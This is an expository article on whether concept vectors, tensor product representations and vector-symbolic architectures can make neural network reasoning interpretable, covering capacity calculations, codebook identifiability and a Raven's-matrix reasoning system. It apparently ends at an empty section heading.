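# Whether Concept-Level Representations Can Make Neural Network Reasoning Interpretable

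## Concepts as vectors, and how vectors are combined

A concept-level representation describes the inside of a neural network in terms that a person can name. Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers, and a single number in a list seldom means anything on its own. Researchers propose treating each list as a combination of *concept vectors*, which are lists of the same length that each stand for one concept, such as "Mexico", "plural" or "deception". Some researchers search for these vectors in existing networks, while others build networks around them from the start. Both groups hope that an engineer or auditor could read which concepts a model is using, change one of them, and know beforehand what the change will do.

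Much of the algebra for combining vectors is older than today's language models. It comes from cognitive scientists who wanted to know how a brain, or any network of simple units, could represent a structured thought.

### Inside a language model

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, so the input "Dogs jump." typically gives three vectors at every layer, two for the words and one for the full stop. These vectors are the model's *internal states*, or activations. In the seven language models that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues examined in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial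 Neural Networks* (2026), a state has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

Each layer computes a change to the vector at a token's position and adds it to that vector. The running total at each position is called the *residual stream*, and every later layer takes its input from it. Anything one layer contributes to the next has to pass through these totals, so they are the obvious place to look for concepts. Each total is a sum by construction, but nothing in the design guarantees that the terms of the sum are concepts.

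### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* turns that guess into a formula:

h ≈ a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

Here h is the internal state, each c is a concept vector, and each a is the strength of that concept in the state. For any one input, nearly all the a's are zero. In an example from *How to track your tangent space* (2026), the state for "Paris" might add up "France", "capital cities" and "art", and would hardly include "baseball". In an example from McCoy and colleagues, every strength is 1, so if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

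Reading a concept back out is easy if the concept vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The *dot product* of h and c, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, then equals the strength of that concept, because every other concept contributes zero. But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a language model presumably has many more concepts than that. Its concept vectors can therefore be at best nearly perpendicular, so each reading picks up a little of the other concepts stored in the same vector. This error is called *crosstalk*, and how much of it is tolerable depends on the number of dimensions and the number of concepts stored in the vector.

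Three common tools rely on the hypothesis. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a concept from another model's internal states. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite internal states as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. *Steering* means adding or removing a concept vector while a model runs to change what the model does.

Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from a 2013 finding by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single direction stood for gender. How far such regularities extend is unclear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% on one collection of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one. The survey also distinguishes a strong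 version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. The strong version looks false, because some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric shells and several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version cannot be refuted by counterexamples, because a defender can always reply that the concept in question is not one of those represented as directions.

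The circle is a problem mainly for the claim that every part of a state is a direction. One can drop that claim and still treat the state as a sum of parts. When the strengths of several concepts rise and fall together, their sum can trace a curve. *How to track your tangent space* therefore describes a state as a sum of points, each taken from a different shape. These shapes are nearly perpendicular to one another, and only some of them are rays.

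The word "linear" also covers several different properties. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes whether a flat boundary separates the values of a concept, whether the same direction always leads from one value to another, and whether the vectors of simple concepts add up to the vector of a compound. A model can have one of these properties without another. For example, a flat boundary in a vision model could separate pictures of three objects from pictures of four, while the step from three to four points one way for cats and another way for cars. A probe would succeed on this model, but a steering vector taken from the cats would fail on the cars. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than one.

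Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the claim for one model, one location in it, one concept and one set of inputs. The choice of concept matters. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones in its internal states were 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to tell *my* stones from *your* stones in the same states were 99% accurate. Similarly, the relation between a country and its capital appears linear in models where the relation between a company and its chief executive does not, and the difference correlates with how often the training text mentions the two items in each pair together. Location matters too. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's last layer, but experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody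 has a good explanation for this yet.

### The binding problem

Suppose the hypothesis holds perfectly for some model. There is still something that a plain sum of word concepts cannot express. Let "cats" be (1, 2), "chase" (3, −1) and "dogs" (2, 1). Then

cats + chase + dogs = (6, 2)

dogs + chase + cats = (6, 2)

Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, (6, 2), and no probe can recover from it who is chasing whom. The same problem arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic and computer code. In vision, the standard example is a scene with a red square and a blue circle. The sum of these four concepts fits a blue square and a red circle equally well. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*, the problem of recording which pieces of information belong together.

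In principle, one could fix the sum by giving each combination its own concept, such as "cats-as-subject" or "cats-as-object". But 10,000 words and 20 grammatical positions would then need 200,000 vectors, instead of the 10,020 needed to represent words and positions separately. Arguably, a more serious problem is that if "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" are unrelated vectors, nothing a network learns about cats in one position carries over to the other. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make both arguments against the idea that language models treat such pairs as indivisible.

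The alternative is to build the vector for a word-position pair from a vector for the word and a vector for the position. A *role* is a position in a structure (subject, first item, numerator), and a *filler* is whatever occupies it. Three operations combine and separate these vectors. *Bundling* adds vectors to produce a sum that resembles each of them. *Binding* combines two vectors into one that records their pairing. *Unbinding* uses that vector and one member of the pair to recover the other, exactly or approximately.

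### The tensor product representation

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out the most transparent method for combining vectors to represent structured symbols. He was responding to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks were inadequate as models of thought because they had no proper way to represent such symbols.

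To bind a filler f to a role r, multiply every entry of f by every entry of r and arrange the products in a grid, with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. This is the tensor product (for two plain vectors, the outer product), written f ⊗ r. A whole structure is the sum of its bound pairs:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

That sum is a *tensor product representation* (TPR). In this example, the fillers are the word vectors from above, and the roles are subject = (1, 0, 0), verb = (0, 1, 0) and object = (1, 0, 1). The role vectors for subject and object overlap on purpose.

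| Grid | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| chase ⊗ verb | 0, 3, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 3, 3, 2 | 3, −1, 1 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 3, 3, 1 | 3, −1, 2 |

The two sentences now differ. Recovering the subject requires an unbinding vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with each of the other roles. Here u = (1, 0, −1) works. Its dot product with the first row of "cats chase dogs" is 3 − 2 = 1, and with the second row it is 3 − 1 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for "cats". Applying the same u to "dogs chase cats" gives (2, 1), the vector for "dogs".

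Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact whenever each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A set of n independent role vectors needs at least n numbers per vector. A simpler procedure skips the computation of u and uses the role vector itself. With subject = (1, 0, 0), the result for "cats chase dogs" is (3, 3), which is "cats" plus "dogs" in equal parts, because the object's role vector resembles the subject's. If the role vectors were perpendicular, this procedure would give the right filler, up to a scaling factor.

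A TPR is still a sum of vectors, and one could call each f ⊗ r a concept vector and say that the linear representation hypothesis holds. The TPR adds a rule for how those vectors relate to one another, and researchers can test its consequences. Replacing "cats" with "dogs" in the subject role changes the representation by (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject, whatever the verb and object are, because their terms cancel. Zhang and McCoy use this cancellation to derive analogies of the king-and-queen kind. They also observe that unbinding is a linear operation, so linear probes should be able to recover the subject, verb and object from a network whose states have this structure. A probe's success does not establish that the states have this structure, though, because a probe can also succeed on states with quite different structure.

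Nobody expects to find such tidy grids in a trained network. McCoy and colleagues work with a more forgiving form, in which the grid passes through a fixed matrix W and a constant shift b:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Multiplying vectors by a matrix can stretch and rotate the space until their numbers look like nonsense to a person. Their geometric arrangement can still survive, and a network can easily undo the transformation. If a state looks unreadable, that is therefore weak evidence that it lacks structure. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have this structure.

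### Vectors that do not grow

The drawback of the tensor product is its size. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers produces a grid of a million, and if that grid must itself serve as a filler, as in "Mary thinks that cats chase dogs", the next binding produces a billion. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) avoids this growth by compressing the grid with circular convolution, an operation from signal processing. It sums the entries along the diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, which reduces the million numbers to 1,000. The compression loses precision, so unbinding returns a noisy version of the filler. To identify the filler, the system must compare this noisy version with the vectors in a *codebook*, a stored table that assigns one known vector to each named concept.

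An even simpler compression keeps only the main diagonal of the grid, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. If every entry is +1 or −1, binding and unbinding become the same operation. Let "subject" be (1, −1, 1, −1) and "cats" be (1, 1, −1, −1). Their product is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying that by "subject" again gives back "cats", because each entry of "subject" is multiplied by itself, which always gives 1. The bound vector has a dot product of zero with both "subject" and "cats", so, unlike a bundle, it resembles neither of its members.

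For the whole sentence, with * for entrywise multiplication, the vector is

x = subject * cats + verb * chase + object * dogs

and multiplying by "subject" gives

subject * x = cats + (subject * verb * chase) + (subject * object * dogs)

The first term is the answer. If the vectors are long and random, the two terms in brackets do not resemble any vector in the codebook. When each vector has 10,000 entries, the dot product of the result with "cats" is about 10,000, while its dot product with any other word is typically within a few hundred of zero.

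Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2003) gave schemes of this sort their common name. It responds to four challenges that the linguist Ray Jackendoff had put to anyone who thinks that neurons implement grammar. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) defines a *vector-symbolic architecture* (VSA) as having a product that stays within the same vector space, an approximate inverse for that product, and a rule for choosing the vectors that serve as basic symbols. The tensor product strictly fails the first condition, because its result is a grid larger than the vectors it combines, but Gayler treats it as the ancestor of the family and many writers include it. Pentti Kanerva, the "Pentti" of the 2025 title, presents the same ideas in his tutorial essay *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009) as a general way of computing with random vectors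 of 10,000 bits. One of its examples treats the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" as vector arithmetic. "Hyperdimensional computing" and "vector-symbolic architecture" now name much the same field.

How well binding solves the binding problem depends on the choice of roles. In Gayler's example, if we bind "little" and "red" separately to "star" and add the results, the sum equals (little + red) * star, which could also describe a single little red star. Giving each object its own identity vector and binding its properties to that vector removes the ambiguity. Smolensky gives a similar example with letters. If the roles are "first" and "second", the strings "ab" and "cd" stored together are indistinguishable from "ad" and "cb", but the confusion disappears if we define a letter's role by its right-hand neighbour. A designer can choose roles that avoid these problems, but a trained network's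 roles come from training, and a researcher who guesses the wrong ones may miss structure that is there.

### From a codebook to a trained network

Vectors may suit concepts for reasons beyond convenience. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) argues that vectors can account for what psychologists know about human concepts. Concepts are graded (people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is one), and distances between vectors can represent this. Concepts also stand in relations, which differences and bindings can represent, and they combine into new thoughts, which VSAs show how to do with vectors. Even if vectors can represent human concepts, the directions in a given network may not match concepts that people have.

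Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that a vector's meaning comes from its relations to other vectors and its role in a computation, so it cannot be determined by looking at the vector alone. This matters a good deal for interpretability. They compare a program that stores fractions as pairs of integers. In the pair (3, 7), 3 is the numerator only because the rules for adding and multiplying treat it as one. Kanerva's random vectors are an engineering example of the same point, since the pattern for "girl" in one system need not resemble the pattern for "girl" in another.

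A purpose-built VSA is readable because its designers wrote the codebook. Researchers have to infer the codebook of a trained language model, and each entry they infer is a hypothesis. A regular geometric pattern is weak evidence on its own, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. VSAs rely on this property. Lee and colleagues report that it weakened an earlier claim to have found meaning in the right angles between a model's concept vectors.

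### Decoding, use and explanation

If a researcher reports finding "cats" in the subject role of a model's internal state, this could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

Saying that a network represents a concept could mean that the concept is *decodable*. Lee and colleagues define this as the existence of a linear map from the network's state to the concept whose average error, over a stated set of inputs, stays within a stated tolerance. A probe can establish decodability, which depends only on the states and inputs, not on the model's behaviour. For example, the states of a network that only counts the words in a sentence may still preserve which animal is the subject. A probe may identify the animal every time, even though the count would be the same for any animal. Similarly, a probe for "deception" may respond because a model is about to deceive its user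 or because the user has pasted in a chapter of a spy novel.

A stronger interpretation of the probe's result is that the model *uses* the concept. To support this, the researcher has to intervene, for example by replacing "cats" with "dogs" in the subject role, letting the model continue from the altered state, and asking it who did the chasing. If the answer changes to match and unrelated answers stay the same, the later computation depends on what the researcher found. An interpretation is *faithful* if it matches what the computation depends on. Like the probe's result, this one applies only to the layer, intervention and sentences that the researcher tested. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often uses the name "linear representation hypothesis" for both decodability and use. A 2024 proof joined probing and steering in a single framework, but its construction covers only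 the last layer, and most probing is done on other layers.

The most ambitious claim is that this concept and others like it *explain* the model's reasoning, which takes more than a faithful reading of each concept. If the model reads "cats chase dogs" and concludes that the dogs will run away, a researcher could decode the subject and the object, and show by intervention that both affect the conclusion, without knowing how the model got from being chased to running away. McCoy and colleagues are careful to say that their formula describes the structure of a finished representation, as a biologist might describe a complete feather. They do not claim to explain how the network builds it. An explanation of the reasoning would have to cover the steps as well as the contents, and include everything that affects the output. The natural test is whether someone who has only the concept readings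 can predict what the model will do with new inputs, including those it gets wrong.

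## What the mathematics allows: how many concepts one vector can hold

A designer who builds a codebook by choosing a random vector for each concept can calculate in advance how many concepts one vector can hold and how often a reading will be wrong. In a trained network, the concept vectors are not chosen at random and not all of them are known, so these guarantees apply only in part.

### Nearly perpendicular vectors

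A space of D dimensions can hold at most D mutually perpendicular vectors, but far more if the vectors only need to be nearly perpendicular. The usual measure of how far two vectors are from perpendicular is *cosine similarity*, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

If two vectors each have D entries that are +1 or −1 at random, their dot product is a sum of D terms, each also +1 or −1 with equal probability. This sum averages zero with a standard deviation of √D. Each vector has length √D, so the cosine of the angle between them is the dot product divided by D. The cosine therefore averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for D = 4,096.

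Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument to count how many such vectors fit. The chance that two random vectors have a cosine above μ or below −μ is at most 2e^(−Dμ²/2). A set of m vectors contains about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds the limit is at most m²e^(−Dμ²/2). If m is less than e^(Dμ²/4), this bound is below 1, so a suitable set must exist. With D = 4,096, that allows about 28,000 vectors at μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at μ = 0.2.

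Doubling D squares these numbers only if μ stays fixed. At μ = 0.05, the formula guarantees only 12 vectors, although 4,096 can be exactly perpendicular. *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (Dhanraj, 2025) gives a formula of the same form but adds that capacity grows exponentially when the tolerance is about 1/√D. This is incorrect because Dμ² is then constant, and so is the number of vectors the formula guarantees.

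A more common mistake is to say that 2^D of these vectors are orthogonal, as Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) do in *Hyperdimensional Probe*. 2^D is the number of *different* vectors with D entries of +1 or −1. Each of them has D neighbours that differ from it in a single entry, and at D = 4,096 the cosine between such neighbours is 0.9995. *Hyperdimensional Probe* cites *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020), which states that n bits can distinguish 2^n numbers, a much weaker property. The mistake does not affect the probe. Its codebook holds 2,996 concepts at D = 4,096, and the measured cosines between them are 0 ± 0.02, about what the calculation predicts.

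### Reading the parts of a sum

When k random codebook vectors are bundled into a sum, the dot product of the sum with one of its parts is D, from the part's match with itself, plus crosstalk from the other k − 1 parts. The sum has a length of about √(kD), so its cosine with each part is about D / (√(kD) × √D) = 1/√k. Its cosine with a codebook vector that is not in the sum is 0 ± 1/√D, whatever k is. Measured by cosine, adding parts therefore weakens the signal without changing the noise.

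Someone who compares the sum with a whole codebook has many chances to be misled. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the largest false match is about √(2 ln N / D). With N = 3,000 and D = 4,096, this is 4/64, or about 0.06. (The approximation runs slightly high.)

An average part therefore ties with the largest false match when 1/√k = 1/16, which happens at k = 256. Complete readings fail much earlier, because crosstalk pushes some parts well below the average. Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, estimate the chance that every part outranks every other word. The gap between the score of a true part and the score of a false one has mean D and variance (2k − 1)D, and there are about N × k such gaps to get right. This gives

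p ≈ 1 − N × k × T(√(D/(2k − 1)))

where T(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than x standard deviations above its mean. The formula is accurate only when errors are rare. For larger k, one can compare the distributions of the lowest true score and the highest false score directly.

| Parts in the sum (k) | Cosine with each part | Chance that the k best matches are exactly the k parts |
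|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | almost 100% |
| 75 | 0.12 | at least 98% |
| 100 | 0.10 | about three in four |
| 120 | 0.09 | about one in three |
| 256 | 0.06 | almost zero |

So with 4,096 dimensions and 3,000 words, a reader can reliably recover every part of a vector that holds up to about 75 parts, but will usually get at least one wrong by 120. Accuracy falls gradually, though. Even at k = 256, the 256 best matches would include about 239 of the true parts and 17 wrong words, but nothing would show the reader which words were wrong.

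Gallant and Okaywe show that, for a fixed error rate, the required number of dimensions, D, grows almost linearly with the number of parts but only logarithmically with the number of other words. By their formula, picking out 20 parts from among 1,000 other vectors without error takes 899 dimensions. For 100 parts and 100,000 others it takes 6,927, and for 1,000 parts and a million others, 90,000. Their simulations of the two smaller cases gave 900 and 7,000. If only 90% of the best matches need to be true parts, 350 and 2,500 dimensions are enough for those two cases.

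All these figures assume random combinations, in which positive and negative crosstalk largely cancel. A guarantee for *every* combination allows fewer parts, because the crosstalk from k parts might all have the same sign and add up to k times the largest cosine in the codebook. In a random codebook of 3,000 words at D = 4,096, the two most similar words have a cosine of about 0.08. Crosstalk is then certain to stay below half the signal only up to about six parts, compared with 75 for random combinations.

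Arranging the vectors more cleverly would not help much. Garg and colleagues prove that if a linear reading must work for every combination of k concepts out of N, the vector's dimension D has to grow roughly as k² log N. A non-linear procedure that searches for the fewest concepts that explain the vector needs only about k log(N/k) dimensions. The difference matters because linear probes and the first step of a typical network layer both read the vector linearly. The linear requirement covers the worst case, which is the relevant case for an auditor worried about rare inputs.

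### What taking signs costs

Adding +1/−1 vectors produces other whole numbers, so some VSAs restore the original format by keeping only the sign of each entry. Each entry then shows which sign was more common among the parts, but not by how much. For large k, this lowers the cosine with each part from 1/√k to about 0.8/√k, and making up the loss takes about 1.6 times as many dimensions. In the worked example, the limit for a 98% reliable reading falls from about 75 parts to just under 50. *Holographic Graph Neuron* (2015) calculates a capacity of 89 vectors for a signed bundle of 10,000 entries, with an error threshold of one in a million.

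Taking signs after each addition is much worse than adding all the vectors first and taking signs once. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) analyzes the repeated method. Once the bundle contains r vectors, the chance that a given entry matches the corresponding entry of the first vector is 1/2 + 1/2^r, so the bundle's cosine with that vector is 2^(1−r). At D = 4,096, the cosine falls to the level of the noise by the seventh vector.

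### The price of binding

Nearly the same arithmetic applies to bound pairs. Unbinding one role from a bundle of k role-filler pairs returns that role's filler plus k − 1 products that behave like random vectors. Schlegel and colleagues measured how many dimensions several schemes needed to recover 15 words, or 15 bound pairs, using a codebook of 1,000 entries.

| Scheme | Dimensions for 15 words | Dimensions for 15 pairs |
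|---|---|---|
| Complex numbers of length 1, multiplied entry by entry | 330 | 340 |
| +1/−1 vectors, plain sum | 470 | 490 |
| Circular convolution (Plate's scheme) | 510 | 520 |
| +1/−1 vectors, signs taken after the sum | 790 | 780 |
| Sparse 0/1 vectors, bound by shifting | 320 | 570 |

Binding requires almost no extra dimensions except in the sparse scheme. The table counts dimensions, but the memory each dimension takes can vary. Each entry in a plain sum of 15 vectors has 16 possible values and needs 4 bits, so 470 entries take 1,880 bits, whereas the signed version takes 790 bits.

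A tensor product representation can avoid all crosstalk between roles if its role vectors are linearly independent. Each role vector then has a nonzero component orthogonal to all the other role vectors, and an unbinding vector that points along this component cancels every other role.

When roles are similar, small errors can spoil this exact recovery. If "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (1, 0.1), the unbinding vector for the subject must be (1, −10). It recovers the filler perfectly from a perfect grid, but it multiplies any error in the second column by ten. This is a serious problem for a network whose states fit the formula only approximately.

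A tensor product can also be small. With 15 roles and fillers of 10 entries, the grid has 150 numbers. Ten entries of +1 or −1 are enough to distinguish 1,000 words, though they leave little margin for noise. The size becomes unmanageable when roles and fillers are both long and structures nest.

### Nested structures and unknown factors

VSAs can represent nested structures without lengthening the vector. To encode the question "What is 842 mod 910?", Dhanraj binds each digit to its place (hundreds, tens or ones) by circular convolution and adds up the three pairs for each number. Dhanraj then binds the first total to the role "first number" and the second to "second number", and adds both results to "modulo" bound to the role "problem type". To find the hundreds digit of the second number, one unbinds "second number", then "hundreds", and looks up the nearest digit in the codebook, which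 is 9. Written out in full, the sum has seven bound terms, so the vector is about as crowded as a bundle of seven. Unbinding a circular convolution is only approximate, which adds some error at every level.

The query is easy because it names every role on the path. Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, show what happens when it does not. They store a tree by binding each leaf to the sequence of left and right turns that leads to it. They mark depth by shifting the entries of "left" and "right", since otherwise two left turns would cancel out (with +1/−1 entries, left * left is a vector of ones). Asking which leaf lies at left-right-left takes one unbinding. Asking where leaf c lies returns a product such as

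right * shifted right * twice-shifted left

plus noise. No codebook of single turns contains this product, and its factors cannot be read one at a time, because a product resembles none of them.

*Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) explains that a factor can be recovered directly if all the others are known, but if none are known, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of factors. Three unknown factors, each from a codebook of 100 words, give a million combinations.

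A *resonator network* searches many combinations at once. To factor a product s = x * y * z, it keeps a running estimate of each factor, starting with the sum of all 100 candidates for that factor. Multiplying s by the estimates for y and z tests all 10,000 pairs of y and z together, because multiplication distributes over addition. The correct pair contributes the true x, and the other pairs contribute mostly noise. A *clean-up memory* then adds up the entries in the codebook for x, weighted by their similarity to the result, and takes the sign of each component. This gives a better estimate of x, which improves the estimates of y and z in the next round. The network repeats the process until the estimates stop changing.

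Frady and colleagues report that the network is not guaranteed to converge, but that it finds the right factors with high probability as long as the number of combinations is within its capacity. The companion paper, *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (2019), compared resonator networks with six other algorithms. In its simulations, capacity grew with the square of the vector's length and was almost two orders of magnitude higher than that of the alternatives. The number of combinations still grows exponentially, however. Doubling the size of three codebooks multiplies it by eight, which requires vectors about 2.8 times as long.

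### When nobody has written the codebook

Everything so far depends on knowing the codebook. When researchers infer one from a trained network's internal states, several different codebooks can fit those states equally well. Consider again the formula that McCoy and colleagues fit to language models:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

If we multiply every filler vector by an invertible matrix A and every role vector by an invertible matrix B, each grid f ⊗ r becomes (Af) ⊗ (Br). This equals (A ⊗ B)(f ⊗ r), where A ⊗ B is a single invertible matrix acting on the whole grid. Replacing W with W(A ⊗ B)⁻¹ cancels the change, so the formula predicts exactly the same states as before. More data therefore cannot show which version of the vectors and W is right.

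The choice can change what the codebook seems to show. With "cats" = (1, 2) and "dogs" = (2, 1), the two fillers have a cosine of 0.8 and look similar. The matrix A with rows (−1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3) turns "cats" into (1, 0) and "dogs" into (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Both codebooks describe the same network, so the similarity of two fitted fillers is not evidence about the network unless something else fixes A.

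The ambiguity does not affect anything that can be expressed in the network's own space. For example, replacing "cats" with "dogs" as the subject changes h by W((dogs − cats) ⊗ subject), which is the same for every choice of A and B. Predictions about such replacements are therefore still testable.

The names of the roles can also be ambiguous. Zhang and McCoy fit the formula to sentences from the template "the … will … the …", in which the subject is always the second word, so a role called "subject" and a role called "second word" give identical fits. Telling them apart requires sentences in which the subject's position varies.

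Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give more reason for optimism. They drop roles and fillers and treat each state as a sum of at most K vectors from a large dictionary. Such a dictionary, if it exists, is unique up to the order of its entries, provided that the vectors' strengths can be recovered from the states and concepts occur in sufficiently rich combinations. Any smaller dictionary that describes the states exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some of them. This is consistent with the argument about A and B, because one could use the theorem to identify the vector for "cats-as-subject" in the network's space, but not to determine how to split it into a vector for "cats" and one for "subject".

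The richness condition is hard to meet because every set of K concepts must occur together, with strengths that vary freely. The example sentences meet neither requirement. Each sentence has only one subject, so "cats-as-subject" never occurs with "dogs-as-subject". The strengths also don't vary, since every strength is 1.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether real dictionaries behave as the theory predicts. Earlier work had found that sparse autoencoders learn different features when only their random starting points differ. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text. For principal component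 analysis, a standard statistical method, the match rate was mostly 0% and never above 15%. These results make it unlikely that the features are accidents of training. However, about 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, and a stable feature need not correspond to a concept that people have or that the model uses.

### When concepts resemble one another

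The capacity formulas also assume that no words are related and that each word's vector is unrelated to the others. A trained network is unlikely to fit these assumptions, because giving similar vectors to similar concepts lets it apply what it learns about one to the other. Gallant and Okaywe acknowledge that similar vectors make words harder to tell apart, but that the similarity serves a purpose.

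Suppose that a state is the sum of ten animal vectors, that "fox" is not among them, and that any two animal vectors have a cosine of 0.3. The sum then has a cosine of 0.61 with each animal it contains and 0.49 with "fox". If the ten vectors were random, the sum would have a cosine of only about 0.32 with each of them. A threshold calibrated on random vectors would therefore wrongly count "fox" as present, since 0.49 is well above 0.32. Adding dimensions would not help, because it reduces only chance similarity, and the animal vectors are similar because their meanings are related.

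A better choice of probe vector can help. Garg and colleagues point out that the vector that *reads* a concept can differ from the vector that *represents* it. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) responds to "cat" and gives zero for "happy", although the two concept vectors are only 45 degrees apart. In general, a probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' vectors, but it can point in quite a different direction from its own concept's vector. Unbinding a tensor product uses the same method, and both can amplify noise. A good probe vector therefore may not be the right one to add when steering.

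To find such a probe, researchers need states in which the concepts vary separately. Peng and colleagues note that one cannot disentangle two features that always occur together in the data. If every deceptive answer in a sample is also long, researchers cannot use that sample to separate the vector for deception from the vector for length, however many dimensions the network has.

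## Reasoning systems built from concept vectors

Several groups have built reasoning systems, mainly for visual puzzles and arithmetic, around a codebook of concept vectors written in advance. These systems show how much of a machine's reasoning people can read when they already know what each vector represents.

### From picture to answer

The best-known example is the *neuro-vector-symbolic architecture* (NVSA), which Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) present in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. A Raven's matrix is a puzzle from an intelligence test. It has nine panels in a 3×3 grid, the last of them blank, and the solver chooses the missing panel from eight candidates. In RAVEN, a large computer-generated collection of these puzzles, the panels contain simple shapes that vary in type, size, colour, number and position. Each attribute follows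 one of four rules along the rows:

- *Constant*: the value stays the same.
- *Progression*: the value rises or falls by 1 or 2 from panel to panel.
- *Arithmetic*: the third value is the sum or difference of the first two.
- *Distribute three*: the same three values appear in every row, in different orders.

NVSA assigns a random vector of 512 entries, each +1 or −1, to each of 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions. Multiplying one vector of each kind entry by entry gives the vector for one of 6,600 possible objects, such as a large grey triangle at the upper left. The vector for a panel is the bundle of its objects' vectors. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, learns to turn the panel's pixels into 512 numbers close to that bundle. NVSA compares the network's output with all 6,600 object vectors and adds up the scores of objects that share an attribute value, which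 gives a probability for every value of every attribute in the panel.

NVSA then translates these probabilities into a second codebook, which is suited to arithmetic. In this codebook, a technique called *fractional power encoding* represents the number v as eᵛ, which is v copies of a random vector e bound together. Binding the vectors for 2 and 3 therefore gives the vector for 5. Each vector in NVSA consists of four blocks of 256 entries with a single 1 in each block, and binding adds the positions of the 1s, wrapping round at the end of the block. In a smaller version with two blocks of ten entries, numbered from 0, if e has its 1s at positions 3 and 7, then e² has them at 6 and 4, and e³ has them at 9 and 1. Binding e² with e³ puts the 1s at 5 and 5, the same positions as in e⁵.

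Suppose that the panels of a puzzle contain these numbers of shapes:

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | ? |

To test the addition rule, NVSA binds the first two vectors in each complete row and compares the result with the third. Both rows match the addition rule, but only the first fits a progression rule, so progression gets a lower score. NVSA applies the rule with the highest score to the last row, where e bound with e gives e², the vector for two shapes. It repeats this for the other attributes and chooses the candidate panel closest to all its predictions.

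The same operations work when the image network's output is uncertain. If it assigns 90% probability to two shapes and 10% to three, the panel's vector is 0.9e² + 0.1e³. Binding that with e gives 0.9e³ + 0.1e⁴, so a single operation covers both possibilities.

An auditor can follow every step after the image network, from the attribute probabilities to the score of each rule and the predicted panel. These readings are faithful by construction because the later steps receive no other information about the image.

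### Where the errors come from

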